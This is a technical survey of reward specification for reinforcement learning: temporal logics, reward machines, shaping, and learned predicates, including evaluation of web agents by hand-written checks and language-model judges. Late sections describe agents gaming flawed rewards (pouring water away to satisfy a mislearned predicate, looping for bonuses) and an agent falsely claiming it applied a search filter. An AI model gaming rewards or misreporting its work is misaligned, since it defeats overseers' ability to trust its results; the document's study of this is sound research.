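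The same three researchers had earlier proved that most LTL objectives lack such a guarantee. An LTL objective can have one only if there is a fixed number of steps within which we can always tell whether a run satisfies it. "Drinks within the first ten steps" meets this condition, but "eventually drinks" does not, because an agent that has not yet drunk may still do so later, however many steps have passed.

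For example, suppose an agent must commit to one of two taps on its first step. One tap never works, and the other gives water on each try with a probability of one in a million. Over an infinite run, the working tap leads to a drink with probability 1 and the broken one with probability 0. But in a thousand practice tries at each tap, almost certainly neither will give water. More practice would help with these taps, but for any number of tries an algorithm fixes in advance, the working tap's probability could be so small that the tries would probably not reveal which tap works. A deadline of 100 steps removes the problem, because the working tap then succeeds in only about one in 10,000 episodes, and choosing the wrong tap barely lowers the agent's chance of a drink.

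The theorem assumes that the learner knows nothing about the transition probabilities and that the guarantee must hold in every environment. If the designer knows that a working tap succeeds at least once in a hundred tries, a fixed amount of practice is enough to tell the two apart. So the theorem doesn't imply that agents will fail to learn "eventually drinks" in an ordinary kitchen. Nor does it apply to LTLf formulas over episodes with a fixed maximum length, because the truth of such a formula is always known by the last step. Yang and his co-authors (2023) identify a broader class of learnable objectives, which they call "computably continuous". Roughly, an objective is in this class if a long enough opening stretch of a run determines the run's value to any desired accuracy.

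Braun considers agents that should maximize their chance of completing a task before a deadline, and shows that neither discounting nor a small penalty per step reliably produces the best policy. The agent needs to observe a clock as well as the machine state, because the best action can depend on the time left. For example, a slow, dependable tap is the better choice early on, but a fast, erratic one is better when only a few steps remain.

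### Degrees of satisfaction

A true-or-false verdict also gives a learning algorithm little feedback. If the agent is rewarded only for satisfying the whole formula, it gets the same reward for nearly succeeding as for never trying. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) addresses this with a version of LTLf in which every formula has a value between 0 and 1. The designer first gives each proposition a value. "And" then takes the smaller of two values, "not" subtracts a value from 1, "eventually" takes the largest value over the remaining steps, and "always" takes the smallest.

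The formula F(drink ∧ F door) means "drinks and afterwards reaches the door". The degree of *drink* is the fraction of a cup that the agent swallows on a given step, and the degree of *door* is the agent's nearness to the door, from 0 at the counter to 1 at the door. Suppose the agent fills the cup, drinks 60 percent of it, walks halfway to the door and then arrives. The formula's value is 0 after each of the first two steps, 0.5 halfway to the door (the smaller of 0.6 and 0.5), and 0.6 on arrival. A yes-or-no version that counts at least half a cup as a drink would stay at 0 until the last step and then jump to 1.

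The choice of operations can produce scores that a designer doesn't want. For example, "eventually" takes a maximum, not a sum, so an agent that drinks half a cup twice scores 0.5 for F drink, the same as one that drinks half a cup once.

Adalat and Belardinelli compile such formulas into reward monitors, machines that output the current value as a reward after every step. They tested them in 12 simulated environments against yes-or-no monitors and against each environment's original handwritten reward. Their measure was task completion, averaged over the episodes of training. The largest gain came in Acrobot, where a two-link arm must swing its tip above a line:

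| Reward | Task completion in Acrobot |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no monitor | 4.84% |
| Quantitative monitor | 94.77% |
| Original handwritten reward | 99.07% |

The quantitative monitor did better than the yes-or-no one in 11 of the 12 environments, though four of those leads were under two percentage points. The exception was Frozen Lake, a small grid, where the quantitative monitor scored 58.96 percent and the yes-or-no monitor 62.16. Adalat and Belardinelli explain that in small grids a measure such as distance to the goal ignores obstacles and can lead the agent into poor areas. The evidence favours degrees over yes-or-no verdicts, but it does not show that a formula can replace careful reward design, since the handwritten reward beat the quantitative monitor in nine environments. The completion measure may also overstate how well the quantitative monitor did in some environments. In Cartpole,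 where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the measure averages the same two degrees that the monitor uses to compute its reward.

The monitor stores its running maxima and minima in numerical registers, so the machine's size grows only linearly with the formula. But the enlarged decision process in the paper pairs the environment's state with the machine state and leaves out the registers. For F drink, the machine state advances the same way whether or not the agent drinks, and only a register records the drink. An agent that sees only the pair is in the same position as a kitchen agent that can't read its bit. The paper states that a policy over these pairs is sufficient, but under its definitions the policy would also need the register values.

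Formulas in signal temporal logic (STL) are built from inequalities over measured quantities, and their temporal operators can carry an interval of real time. If v is the number of millilitres the agent swallows on a step, F₍₀,₆₀₀₎(v − 200 ≥ 0) means that the agent swallows at least 200 millilitres in one step at some point in the first 600 seconds. Each formula also has a robustness score, which is positive if the formula is satisfied and negative if it is violated, and its size shows by how much. If the most the agent swallows in one step during that time is 250 millilitres, the score is 50, and if it is 150, the score is −50.

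*Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026) points out that these scores are maxima and minima over a stretch of history, so a reward equal to the score is non-Markovian. Some earlier methods added recently visited states to the current one, which becomes impractical when the formula covers a long period. The paper instead translates the formula into an automaton with a clock, and adds its machine states and clock readings to the agent's state. It proves that any policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1.

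They also use the expected score only for evaluation, not as the objective to maximize. Suppose one policy always satisfies the formula with a score of 10, while another scores 100 in half of its episodes and −20 in the rest. The second policy has a higher average score, 40, but violates the formula in half of its episodes.

### Conditions on data that is not boolean

STL allows inequalities over numbers, but many tasks also involve names, records and other kinds of data. *Do It for HER* (Olivieri, Gianola and colleagues, 2026) describes a warehouse robot that must reach an object identified as H123 and weighing less than 10. In plain LTLf, "the robot is at the right object" is a single proposition, and somebody has to write separate code that measures the distance, checks the identifier and looks up the weight. That code usually has to be rewritten for the next task.

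Their framework uses an extension of LTLf in which a first-order formula can take the place of a proposition. For the warehouse robot, it is

(x − x₀)² + (y − y₀)² < r² ∧ i = "H123" ∧ weight < 10

where (x, y) is the robot's position, (x₀, y₀) is the object's, r is the permitted distance and i is the identifier. A general-purpose solver evaluates the condition at each step, so a new task needs a new formula but no new code. The full logic also has quantifiers ("for every object") and an operator that refers to a variable's value at the next step. These features can make formulas undecidable, so Olivieri and colleagues pick out a fragment in which each condition behaves like an ordinary proposition, and the translation into automata still works.

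The rewards are still sparse because the agent earns nothing until it meets a condition. The framework therefore adds hindsight experience replay, which relabels a failed attempt as a success at whatever goal the agent reached. The explicit numbers in the formula make this possible, because a robot that stops at the wrong place has still reached some (x₀, y₀). In the continuous-control experiments, a version of the technique tailored to the formulas was essential for solving the more complex goals.

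In terms of the kitchen example, the extension moves part of the labelling function L into the formula, where a reader can inspect it, but it does not supply the content of L. For example, "the water level in the cup falls by 200 millilitres" is easy to write as arithmetic, but it is true whether the agent drinks the water or pours it away.

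## Writing the predicate as a reward machine

A formula is either true or false of a trace, but a learning algorithm needs a number after every step. A reward machine produces those numbers and stores the memory they depend on. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2018) introduced reward machines in *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning*. They argued that it is reasonable to assume an agent doesn't know how its environment works, but that there is less reason to hide the reward function's structure from the agent, because somebody has to program that function.

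The simplest kind of reward machine has four parts:

- a finite set U of machine states, including a starting state u₀;
- a set F of terminal states, which end the task (this set can be empty);
- a transition function δᵤ(u, σ), which gives the next machine state from the current one and the set σ of propositions that hold at this step;
- a reward function δᵣ(u, σ), which gives the reward for the step as a number.

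A more general kind of reward machine outputs a Markovian reward function r(s, a, s′) instead of a number, so the reward can also depend on details such as how much water the agent spills.

The 2018 definition computed the propositions from the state that the agent reaches. That would fail in the kitchen, where drinking and pouring lead to the same state. Toro Icarte and colleagues later let the labelling function depend on the state, the action and the next state, as it does here. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) proposes machines that need no separate labelling function. *RM-VLM* (2026) builds machines from task descriptions in ordinary language. Each machine has one accepting and one rejecting terminal state, so the final state also shows whether the episode succeeded or failed.

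### The machine for "has drunk"

This machine has two states, u₀ for "has not drunk" and u₁ for "has drunk". A transition labelled *drink* leads from u₀ to u₁. The machine stays in u₀ on every step without a drink, and once it reaches u₁ it stays there whatever the agent does.

The last three columns of this table show the three ways of rewarding the predicate described earlier.

| Machine state | Propositions | Next machine state | One-time reward | Per-step reward | Reward at the door |
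|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | none | u₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₀ | door | u₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₀ | drink | u₁ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| u₁ | none, or drink | u₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| u₁ | door | u₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The two kitchen histories take the machine through these states:

| Step | First agent | Machine state afterwards | Second agent | Machine state afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fills (no proposition) | u₀ | fills (no proposition) | u₀ |
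| 2 | drinks (drink) | u₁ | pours (no proposition) | u₀ |
| 3 | leaves (door) | u₁ | leaves (door) | u₀ |

With the reward at the door, the last step therefore earns 1 for the first agent and 0 for the second.

### Pairing the machine with the environment

The product of the environment and the machine is an MDP whose states are pairs (s, u). When the agent takes action a, the environment moves to s′ with its usual probability p(s′ | s, a), and the machine moves to u′ = δᵤ(u, L(s, a, s′)). Including u in the state makes the reward Markovian, as the added bit did in the kitchen example. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that every policy over pairs has the same expected return in the product as in the original problem.

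Any ordinary learning algorithm can therefore run on the product. Q-learning, for example, keeps an estimate q(s, u, a) of the return from taking action a in the pair (s, u). After each step it moves that estimate towards

r + γ max q(s′, u′, a′)

where the maximum is over the next action a′. If the episode has ended, it moves the estimate towards r alone. With the reward at the door, standing at the counter with an empty cup has a value of 0.81 in machine state u₀ and 1 in u₁. The best action differs too: fill the cup in u₀, and walk to the door in u₁.

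*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* tests whether the agent needs to see the machine state. An agent on a grid had to visit letters in a fixed order, and a wrong letter ended the attempt. Agents that could see the machine state learned to succeed every time within 1,000 episodes. An earlier system, RMLGym, computed rewards from the same task specification, but its agent could not see the machine state and never learned the task reliably.

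The product also assumes that the agent can see the environment's state. If the kitchen agent can't see whether its cup is full, it can't decide whether to fill the cup or drink just by remembering that it has not drunk. A machine for this case would also have to track when the cup is filled and emptied.

### When drinking competes with another goal

Suppose a run never ends and drinking is the only goal. At the moment of drinking, the one-time reward is worth 1, while the per-step reward is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Multiplying every return by ten doesn't change which policy is best, so under either reward the agent should drink as early as it can.

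The factor of ten matters when the agent has another task. *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics* (Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé, 2026) runs several machines side by side and adds up their rewards, each multiplied by a weight. For example, a second machine might give a reward B when the agent first reaches the door, and the run might then continue while the agent stands outside. Leaving at once is worth B. Filling the cup and drinking first delays B by two steps, so it is worth 0.9 + 0.81B with the one-time reward and 9 + 0.81B with the per-step reward. The agent should drink first if B is below about 4.74 with the one-time reward, or below about 47.4 with the per-step reward. A weight of 0.1 on the per-step machine would make the two thresholds equal.

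If the episode ends at the door, as in the original kitchen, leaving also ends the per-step reward. The best plan is then to drink and stay forever if B is below 9, and to leave without drinking if B is above 9. At exactly 9, the plans tie. Drinking once and then leaving is never the single best plan, even though the machine tracks the predicate perfectly. With the one-time reward, it is the single best plan for any B between 0 and 4.74.

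A small repeated reward can also disrupt learning without changing the best policy. To keep the best policy unchanged, *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen, 2026) uses the condition ε/(1 − γ) < 1, where ε is the repeated reward and the main task earns 1. Waiting one more step then gains ε but lowers the discounted value of the main reward by 1 − γ, which is larger.

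In one of their environments, the agent had to find an invisible path by trial and error, and each wrong step sent it back to the start. They added a reward of about 0.0008 for re-entering tiles it already knew. With γ at 0.995, these rewards could total at most 0.16, so finding the path was still optimal. But the success rates of five types of network with memory fell from 14–20 percent to 2–7 percent. A reward of 0.1 for progress along the path raised them to 26–75 percent. Two reward functions with the same optimal policy can therefore produce very different agents after the same amount of training.

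### Using the machine's structure to learn faster

Plain Q-learning on the product estimates values for each pair separately, so a kitchen agent would have to learn to walk to the door once for u₀ and again for u₁, although walking works the same way in both. The two papers by Toro Icarte and colleagues describe several ways to avoid this repetition.

One method is to relabel each experience for every machine state. Suppose an agent that has not drunk walks to the door and gets no reward. The machine state doesn't affect how the environment responds, so the algorithm can work out that the same walk would have earned 1 in u₁. It learns from both versions, so even an agent that has never drunk learns the value of leaving after a drink. The later paper calls this method counterfactual experiences for reward machines, or CRM.

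The original 2018 algorithm, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM), uses the same idea but keeps a separate value function for each machine state. The two methods are equivalent when the values are stored in a table but differ when neural networks estimate them. Relabelling requires an off-policy algorithm, which can learn from steps that its current policy would not have taken.

Tabular Q-learning with relabelling is still guaranteed to converge to an optimal policy, provided that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The proof for Q-learning still applies because each invented experience has the same transition probabilities as a real one.

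Another method splits the task into options, which are small policies that each try to bring about one transition of the machine. In the kitchen, one option would take the machine from u₀ to u₁ by getting a drink. A higher-level policy chooses which option to follow next. This gives the agent nearer targets, but it can lead to a worse overall plan. If one tap is two steps from the agent and ten from the door, and another is four steps from the agent and two from the door, the drinking option learns to use the nearer tap, so the whole trip takes 12 steps instead of 6.

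### Reward shaping

Shaping adds rewards for partial progress. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that it leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged if the extra reward has the form

γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

where x and x′ are the states before and after the step, and Φ, the potential, is any function that assigns a number to each state. In the product, x is a pair (s, u), so the potential can depend on the machine state.

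The guarantee follows from adding up the discounted extra rewards over an episode. Every potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these cancel. After T steps, the total is γᵀΦ(x_T) − Φ(x₀). If the potential is 0 at the end of every episode, only −Φ(x₀) is left, so all policies with the same starting state gain or lose the same amount.

For example, take the reward at the door, and let the potential be 0 in u₀, 1 in u₁ and 0 once the episode ends. The agent that fills, drinks and leaves now receives:

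- 0 for filling the cup;
- 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9 for drinking;
- 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 for reaching the door.

Its return is still 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, but the reward now arrives when the agent drinks. An agent that drinks and never leaves loses 0.1 on every later step, because 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1. After discounting, these losses cancel the 0.81 it gained, so its return is still 0, whereas later losses would not cancel a plain bonus for drinking.

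Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the potential automatically by treating the machine as a small MDP in which any set of propositions can be made true at will. They use the negative of each machine state's value in this MDP as its potential. The resulting rewards can look odd. In a task where the agent must carry coffee to an office without stepping on decorations, breaking a decoration before fetching the coffee earns 0.9 immediately. The guarantee still holds because shaping adds the same 0.9 to the return of every policy from the start, but it doesn't rule out an agent being drawn towards the decorations early in training.

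### The office, craft and water worlds

The 2018 experiments used three simulated worlds. The office world is a small grid with four tasks, such as delivering coffee and mail. The craft world, based on Minecraft, has ten tasks, such as collecting wood and iron and then using a factory to make a bridge. In the water world, coloured balls bounce around a box, and the agent must touch them in a certain order. Positions and velocities in the water world are continuous, so its agents used neural networks.

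Toro Icarte and colleagues compared QRM with Q-learning on the product and with two option-based methods, one of which used the machine to discard useless options. In the office world, over 30 trials, QRM quickly learned to perform every task optimally. The option-based methods settled on worse policies, and Q-learning had not found an optimal policy by the end of training. QRM also did best in the craft world, on ten random maps. Its neural version did best in the water world, although it has no convergence guarantee.

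The later paper repeated these comparisons with CRM, options for each transition of the machine, and shaping. CRM and the options both beat the plain product in every experiment. The options often learned faster than CRM at first but settled on worse policies. Shaping helped Q-learning and CRM in the two grid worlds but made every method worse in the water world when the agents learned several tasks at once. In the office world, CRM's advantage over Q-learning was smaller when the agent had only one task to learn.

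The paper also tested the methods on a simulated running robot with six joints. When the robot had to run back and forth between two points, CRM completed an average of 9 laps by the end of learning, compared with about 6 for options. The option policies ran at full speed until they reached each point and then overshot it, while the CRM agent slowed down in time to turn. When the robot only had to run forward past a series of markers, options did best and CRM was unreliable. Relabelling didn't help much in that task, because experience from one stage seldom earned a reward when relabelled for another.

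These gains are measured in environment steps, and they require extra computation. The table shows the average running time when agents learned several tasks at once.

| World | Plain product | CRM | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 2.9 seconds | 32.1 seconds | 38.6 seconds |
| Craft | 1.3 minutes | 49.2 minutes | 62.4 minutes |
| Water | 3.1 hours | 23.4 hours | 37.1 hours |

If each step moves a real robot, the exchange is clearly worthwhile. In a fast simulator, learning on the plain product could take many more steps in the same computing time, though this doesn't always help. On the back-and-forth task, it was still no better than random after 30 million steps and more than three days.

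All of these agents had a correct handwritten machine and event detectors that never failed. The results therefore show how much a known machine helps a learner, but not how to infer one from data or what happens when the labels are wrong. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) addresses the problem of wrong labels.

### From an LTLf formula to a reward

Because every LTLf formula has an equivalent automaton, a designer can write a formula and convert it into a reward machine. *Lecture 2*, a set of teaching slides by Alechina and Logan, describes the usual method, in which the machine gives a reward of 1 for entering an accepting terminal state, −∞ for entering a rejecting one, and 0 otherwise.

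This works directly for "has drunk", which stays true once it becomes true. The automaton for "drinks exactly once" enters an accepting state at the first drink and leaves it at the second, so a reward for entering that state would also go to an agent that later drinks again. The machine must instead give the reward when the *door* proposition becomes true, and only if it is still in the accepting state.

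Alechina and Logan state that an optimal policy for such a machine is guaranteed to satisfy the formula whenever that is possible. The infinite penalty is important for this guarantee. Suppose a quick tap gives water immediately with probability 0.8 and otherwise floods the kitchen, which violates the formula and ends the episode. A slow tap always gives water, but three steps later. If a violation merely earns 0, the quick tap is worth 0.8 and the slow one 0.9³ = 0.729, so the optimal agent uses the quick tap. With a penalty of −∞, it uses the slow one. But if every tap had some chance of flooding the kitchen, all policies that try to drink would be worth −∞, and a careful agent would score no better than a reckless one.

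The resulting reward distinguishes only success from failure, whereas a designer can write graded rewards directly into a machine. Another objection, from Gómez Ruiz and colleagues, is that automatic translation typically produces large automata that hide the original task. They keep the machine small and use STL formulas to detect the events that trigger its transitions.

### Adding counters and stacks

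An ordinary reward machine doesn't have enough memory to compute "has drunk more water than coffee", but a machine with a stack can compute it. The stack holds one token for each drink by which the leading beverage is ahead, and the machine's state records which beverage is leading. Each drink of the leading beverage adds a token, and each drink of the other removes one.

*Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (Varricchione, Klassen and colleagues, 2025) defines reward machines that have a stack. In its example, an agent finds a treasure in a maze and must return by the same route. The machine puts each move on the stack on the way in and checks the moves off in reverse order on the way out.

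The product now includes the stack's contents, which can make it very large. With four directions, there are about 1.4 million possible stacks for routes of up to ten moves. Varricchione and colleagues therefore also consider policies that see only the top k symbols. With k = 1, there are five possibilities (four directions or an empty stack). Seeing one symbol is enough in the maze because the top symbol determines the next move.

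They prove that seeing only the top k symbols of the stack is as good as seeing the whole stack if all stacks with the same top k symbols have the same value and the same best actions. The water-and-coffee task can violate this condition. An agent that is one coffee behind should perhaps drink two waters before leaving, and one that is thirty behind should give up, but both see the same token on top.

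Counting reward automata use counters instead of a stack. With two or more counters, they are as powerful as a general-purpose computer, but the number of states in the product grows with the values the counters can reach.

The machines in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* get their memory from RML, a language for checking the behaviour of running software. RML formulas can store numbers in variables. Suppose the kitchen has plenty of cups, and the agent must fill some number of them and then drink exactly as many. Adapted from an example in the paper, the specification is:

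- Main = Fill⟨1⟩
- Fill⟨n⟩ = fill, then either Fill⟨n + 1⟩ or Drink⟨n − 1⟩
- Drink⟨n⟩ = drink, then Drink⟨n − 1⟩ if n > 0, and otherwise stop

The monitor rewrites the formula after each event, as in LTLf progression. After the agent fills two cups, the remaining formula is "either Fill⟨3⟩ or Drink⟨1⟩". The first drink reduces this to Drink⟨0⟩, and the second completes the task. The remaining formula is the machine state, which the agent observes along with the environment state. An ordinary reward machine can do this for any fixed maximum number of cups, but no single one can do it for every number.

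The system can also give a reward whenever the remaining formula changes, which the paper describes as an automated form of reward shaping. But a fixed bonus for each change doesn't have the form γΦ(x′) − Φ(x), so the guarantee that optimal policies stay the same doesn't apply. If a task has a loop, the agent might do best by going round it repeatedly to collect bonuses.

In the main experiment, an agent on a grid read a number N between 1 and 10, then had to visit two letters in order and a third letter N times. For values of N up to 3, the RML agent learned faster than a counting reward automaton with ordinary Q-learning, but slower than one with relabelled experience. For larger values, only the RML agent succeeded. That difference reflects how convenient the specifications are to write more than how well the agents learn, because the counting automata had been written to recognize only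 the numbers 1 to 3. Someone could have added the other numbers by hand, one at a time, whereas the RML formula covers every number with a single variable.

Even when the formula is short, the agent needs a value estimate for every combination of environment state and remaining formula, and an unbounded counter makes the number of combinations infinite. Tabular Q-learning is then no longer guaranteed to converge. The experiments used tasks with a finite number of monitor states, which avoided the problem.

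## The argument for learning the predicate from labelled rollouts

Formulas and reward machines both depend on somebody writing the predicate down correctly. The alternative is to collect rollouts, ask people whether the predicate is true of each one, and fit a function to their answers. A designer who struggles to define "has drunk water" could show labellers a few hundred kitchen rollouts and train a program to reproduce their verdicts. The argument for doing this has four premises:

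1. For many predicates, a correct definition is hard to write.
2. People who see a rollout can still tell whether the predicate is true of it.
3. A feasible number of labels determines the predicate well enough.
4. The learned predicate stays accurate on the behaviour of an agent that later trains on it.

There is no reason to collect labels if definitions are easy to write, and learning from labels produces the wrong predicate if any of the other three premises is false.

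### How well people write and read formulas

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people misunderstand LTL. Two of them had noticed a mistake in a robotics talk's introduction to LTL that neither the speaker nor the rest of the audience noticed. They tested 57 students on an applied logic course, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and later 11 more students who explained their reasoning aloud. Participants translated English sentences into formulas, translated formulas into English, and decided whether a given trace satisfied a given formula.

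| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to formula, wrong answers | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Formula to English, wrong answers | 23% | 15% | 24% |
| Judging a trace, answers showing a misconception | 12% | 3% | 14% |

The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always" (G). Suppose the rule is that whenever the agent exercises, it drinks on the next step. The correct formula is G(exercise → X drink), where → means "if … then". Without the G, the formula constrains only step 1, so an agent that fills its cup, then exercises and never drinks would satisfy it. When reading formulas, about half of the first group forgot that "φ until ψ" (φ U ψ) requires ψ to happen. Such a reader would think ¬door U drink is true of an agent that neither drinks nor leaves.

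The error rates might be lower in practice, because software can help people test what their formulas mean. The students could check that their formulas were grammatical, but the instructions did not encourage them to test the meaning.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people a harder task. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a signal temporal logic formula that constrained the blue team's plans. They had to say whether the formula was valid (every plan that satisfied it would win), some plans that satisfied it would lose, or no plan could satisfy it. Each person judged 30 cases, with the formula presented as symbols, indented English text or a decision tree. The average score was 45 percent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Since half of the formulas were valid, answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50 percent.

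Participants tended to approve whatever they saw, so they were usually right about valid formulas and usually wrong about formulas that allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suspect that people stopped looking once they found one winning plan. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who claimed it were just as confident when wrong as when right. The English version did not measurably improve accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole explanation. Siu and colleagues also looked at 25 papers that claimed formal specifications are easy for people to interpret, and found that none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors.

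Both studies support the first premise for rules with several interacting parts, but they provide little evidence about "has drunk", which needs a single operator. Both gave participants the propositions, such as which light was on or where a player stood. So in terms of f(h) = g(L(h)), they measured how hard it is to write and check g, but not how hard it is to write and check the labelling function L.

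### Hand-written checks on web agents

Web agents, which are language models that operate a browser, provide evidence about definitions that include L. Benchmark designers often write a separate check for each task to decide whether the agent has completed it. *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025) compared such checks with six experts' labels for 1,302 rollouts from four models on five benchmarks. It also tested language-model judges, which read a description of the rollout and return a verdict.

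| Evaluator | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written checks | 83.8% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4o judge | 69.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 64.3% | 89.8% |

Precision is the share of the rollouts passed by the evaluator that the experts also passed. Recall is the share of the rollouts passed by the experts that the evaluator also passed. The hand-written checks therefore rejected 44 percent of the rollouts that the experts accepted. In one task, the agent had to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It gave the right park in a full sentence, and the check rejected the answer because it contained more than the park's name.

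Such errors can change which agent looks better. On the WebArena benchmark, the experts gave GPT-4o a success rate of 42.3 percent and Qwen2.5-VL 33.3 percent. Under the checks, GPT-4o's rate was 25.6 percent and Qwen2.5-VL's was 29.5 percent.

The judges made the opposite mistake more often. When a user asked for a box of cereal, one agent put it in the shopping cart and stopped there, but the judge reported a purchase.

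No judge in that study reached 70 percent precision, but newer ones do better. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports accuracies of 76 to 91 percent for judges tested on 931 rollouts of agents operating phones. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that writes criteria for the task, then finds the most relevant screenshots for each one. It wrongly passed 1 percent of the failed rollouts in a set of 140 that the team used during development, and 8 percent of those in a separate set of 106.

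Hand-written checks still vary widely in quality. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 rollouts that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. They concluded that 16 were successes and that another 7 came from broken tasks, such as one that asked for the battery level of a machine without a battery reading. In WebArena, 5 of the 23 recorded failures were successes. In WorkArena, where the checks look up records in a business database, none of the 24 failure verdicts was wrong, although the true error rate could still be as high as about 14 percent. In the study by Lù and colleagues, experts also agreed with every success that the WorkArena checks reported.

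So the first premise is much weaker where the environment reliably records the relevant fact. It is stronger where success can take many forms or depends on how the agent got there. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that rollouts of computer-using agents depend on the path taken, whereas checks like those in the OSWorld benchmark use only the final state. Such a check would not distinguish the two agents in the kitchen, because both end at the door with an empty cup.

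### What labellers can recognize

Lù and colleagues had a second expert label one model's WebArena rollouts, and the two experts agreed on success in 89.3 percent of cases. The nine graduate students who labelled rollouts for Wang and colleagues agreed in 88.4 percent of cases. If two labellers make mistakes equally often and independently, 89 percent agreement means each is right about 94 percent of the time. A majority vote among three such labellers would be wrong only about 1 percent of the time.

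The independence assumption is doubtful, because labellers can all miss the same detail. Rosset and colleagues asked people to judge rollouts before and after reading the reasoning produced by the team's verifier. People changed their verdict in 16.6 percent of cases, nearly always from success to failure after reading about a problem in the verifier's output. Some may have deferred to the verifier. The team also re-examined 30 rollouts that the experts in *AgentRewardBench* had labelled as successes, and judged 8 to be failures under its own guidelines. Some of the rejections counted as errors by the hand-written checks may therefore have been correct.

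Part of the disagreement is about what counts as success. If a user asks an agent to book a table through one website and it books the same table through another, reasonable people can differ on whether it succeeded. The labellers in this study had a Cohen's kappa of 0.53 to 0.57 on whether the agent had succeeded, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Agreement can be much higher when annotators have specific criteria. In *LPS-Bench* (2026), two annotators labelled rollouts as safe or unsafe by a criterion written for each case, and agreed on 210 of 216. In *ATBench* (2026), three annotators used a general taxonomy to classify how an agent had failed, and matched the final labels on only 60 to 72 percent of 50 rollouts. The tasks differ, since choosing among several categories is harder than choosing between two. But the comparison points to a tension between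 the first two premises, because a criterion written for each case is already part of a definition. People may therefore label most reliably where someone could have written a definition anyway.

Labellers also need to see the relevant events. Wang and colleagues studied 48 rollouts that nearly all their GPT-based judges got wrong. In 7 of them, the screenshots did not show the decisive change, and a person with the same screenshots would have the same difficulty. In 12 others, the judges relied too much on the last screenshot and missed earlier evidence, a mistake people can avoid by watching the whole recording.

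When screenshots are not enough, labellers can use other evidence. The experts in *AgentRewardBench* could open the website. Under the review procedure in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026), the state of the environment ranks above screenshots. The agent's own account can never override what reviewers observe, which matters because agents can misreport what they have done. Lù and colleagues describe a judge that accepted an agent's false claim to have applied a search filter.

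Extra evidence makes the labels more accurate, but the learned predicate may not have access to it. For example, labellers could use a sensor in the sink to detect that the agent poured its water away, but a predicate whose only input is the video could not learn to reproduce their labels.

### When labels determine the predicate

A learner must assume some structure to infer the predicate's value on unlabelled rollouts. Suppose each step of an episode contains a drink, a pour or neither. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible ten-step traces, and labelling a thousand of them leaves the predicate's value on the other 58,049 undetermined without such an assumption. If the learner considers only two-state automata, there are 256 candidates (64 ways to arrange the transitions times 4 ways to choose the accepting states), many of which compute the same predicate.

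The third premise therefore requires the candidates to include the correct predicate, or something close to it. "Has drunk exactly once" needs three states, so a two-state automaton cannot represent it, however many labels there are.

The labelled rollouts must also separate the correct predicate from its rivals. If every agent in the sample that emptied its cup did so by drinking, "has drunk" and "has emptied the cup" fit the labels equally well. A thousand more rollouts of the same kind would not help, whereas one rollout with a pour would settle the question. (How many randomly drawn examples are enough is a matter for the section on learning automata.)

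Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, give an exact answer for a related problem. Their learner is given the environment's dynamics and the way an agent's choices depend on the states it has visited, but no labels or rewards. From this it has to infer both the labelling function and the transitions of a reward machine. If the environment has |S| states and the machine has at most u, sequences longer than |S|u² states add no further constraints. Their labelling function depends only on the current state, so the kitchen would need a fifth state to record a swallow. With two machine states, the limit would then be 5 × 2² = 20 states. They also describe a version that needs less data because it chooses which sequences to ask about next. Someone collecting labels could likewise choose rollouts on which the remaining candidate predicates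 disagree.

Systematic labelling errors would remain even with unlimited data. If labellers consistently mistake pouring for drinking, more labels only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong predicate.

### What must hold after training

A learned predicate's accuracy is measured on rollouts from particular agents, and training an agent on the predicate then changes its behaviour. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 labelled rollouts contain a pour and no drink, and that the learned predicate counts these as drinking but is right about the rest. Its accuracy is 99 percent. Drinking takes two steps, pouring takes one, and the agent receives a reward of 1 at the door if the learned predicate is true. With γ at 0.9, drinking and leaving has a discounted return of 0.729, while pouring and leaving has a return of 0.81. The optimal agent therefore always pours and leaves without drinking, and the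 predicate is wrong in every episode.

The fourth premise holds only if the predicate is accurate on whatever behaviour the training encourages, including behaviour that was rare or absent in the labelled rollouts, or if people keep labelling new rollouts as the agent changes. Two of the main questions in *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* are how close a learned specification must be to the intended one before an agent can safely optimize it, and whether a given learning method is guaranteed to get that close.

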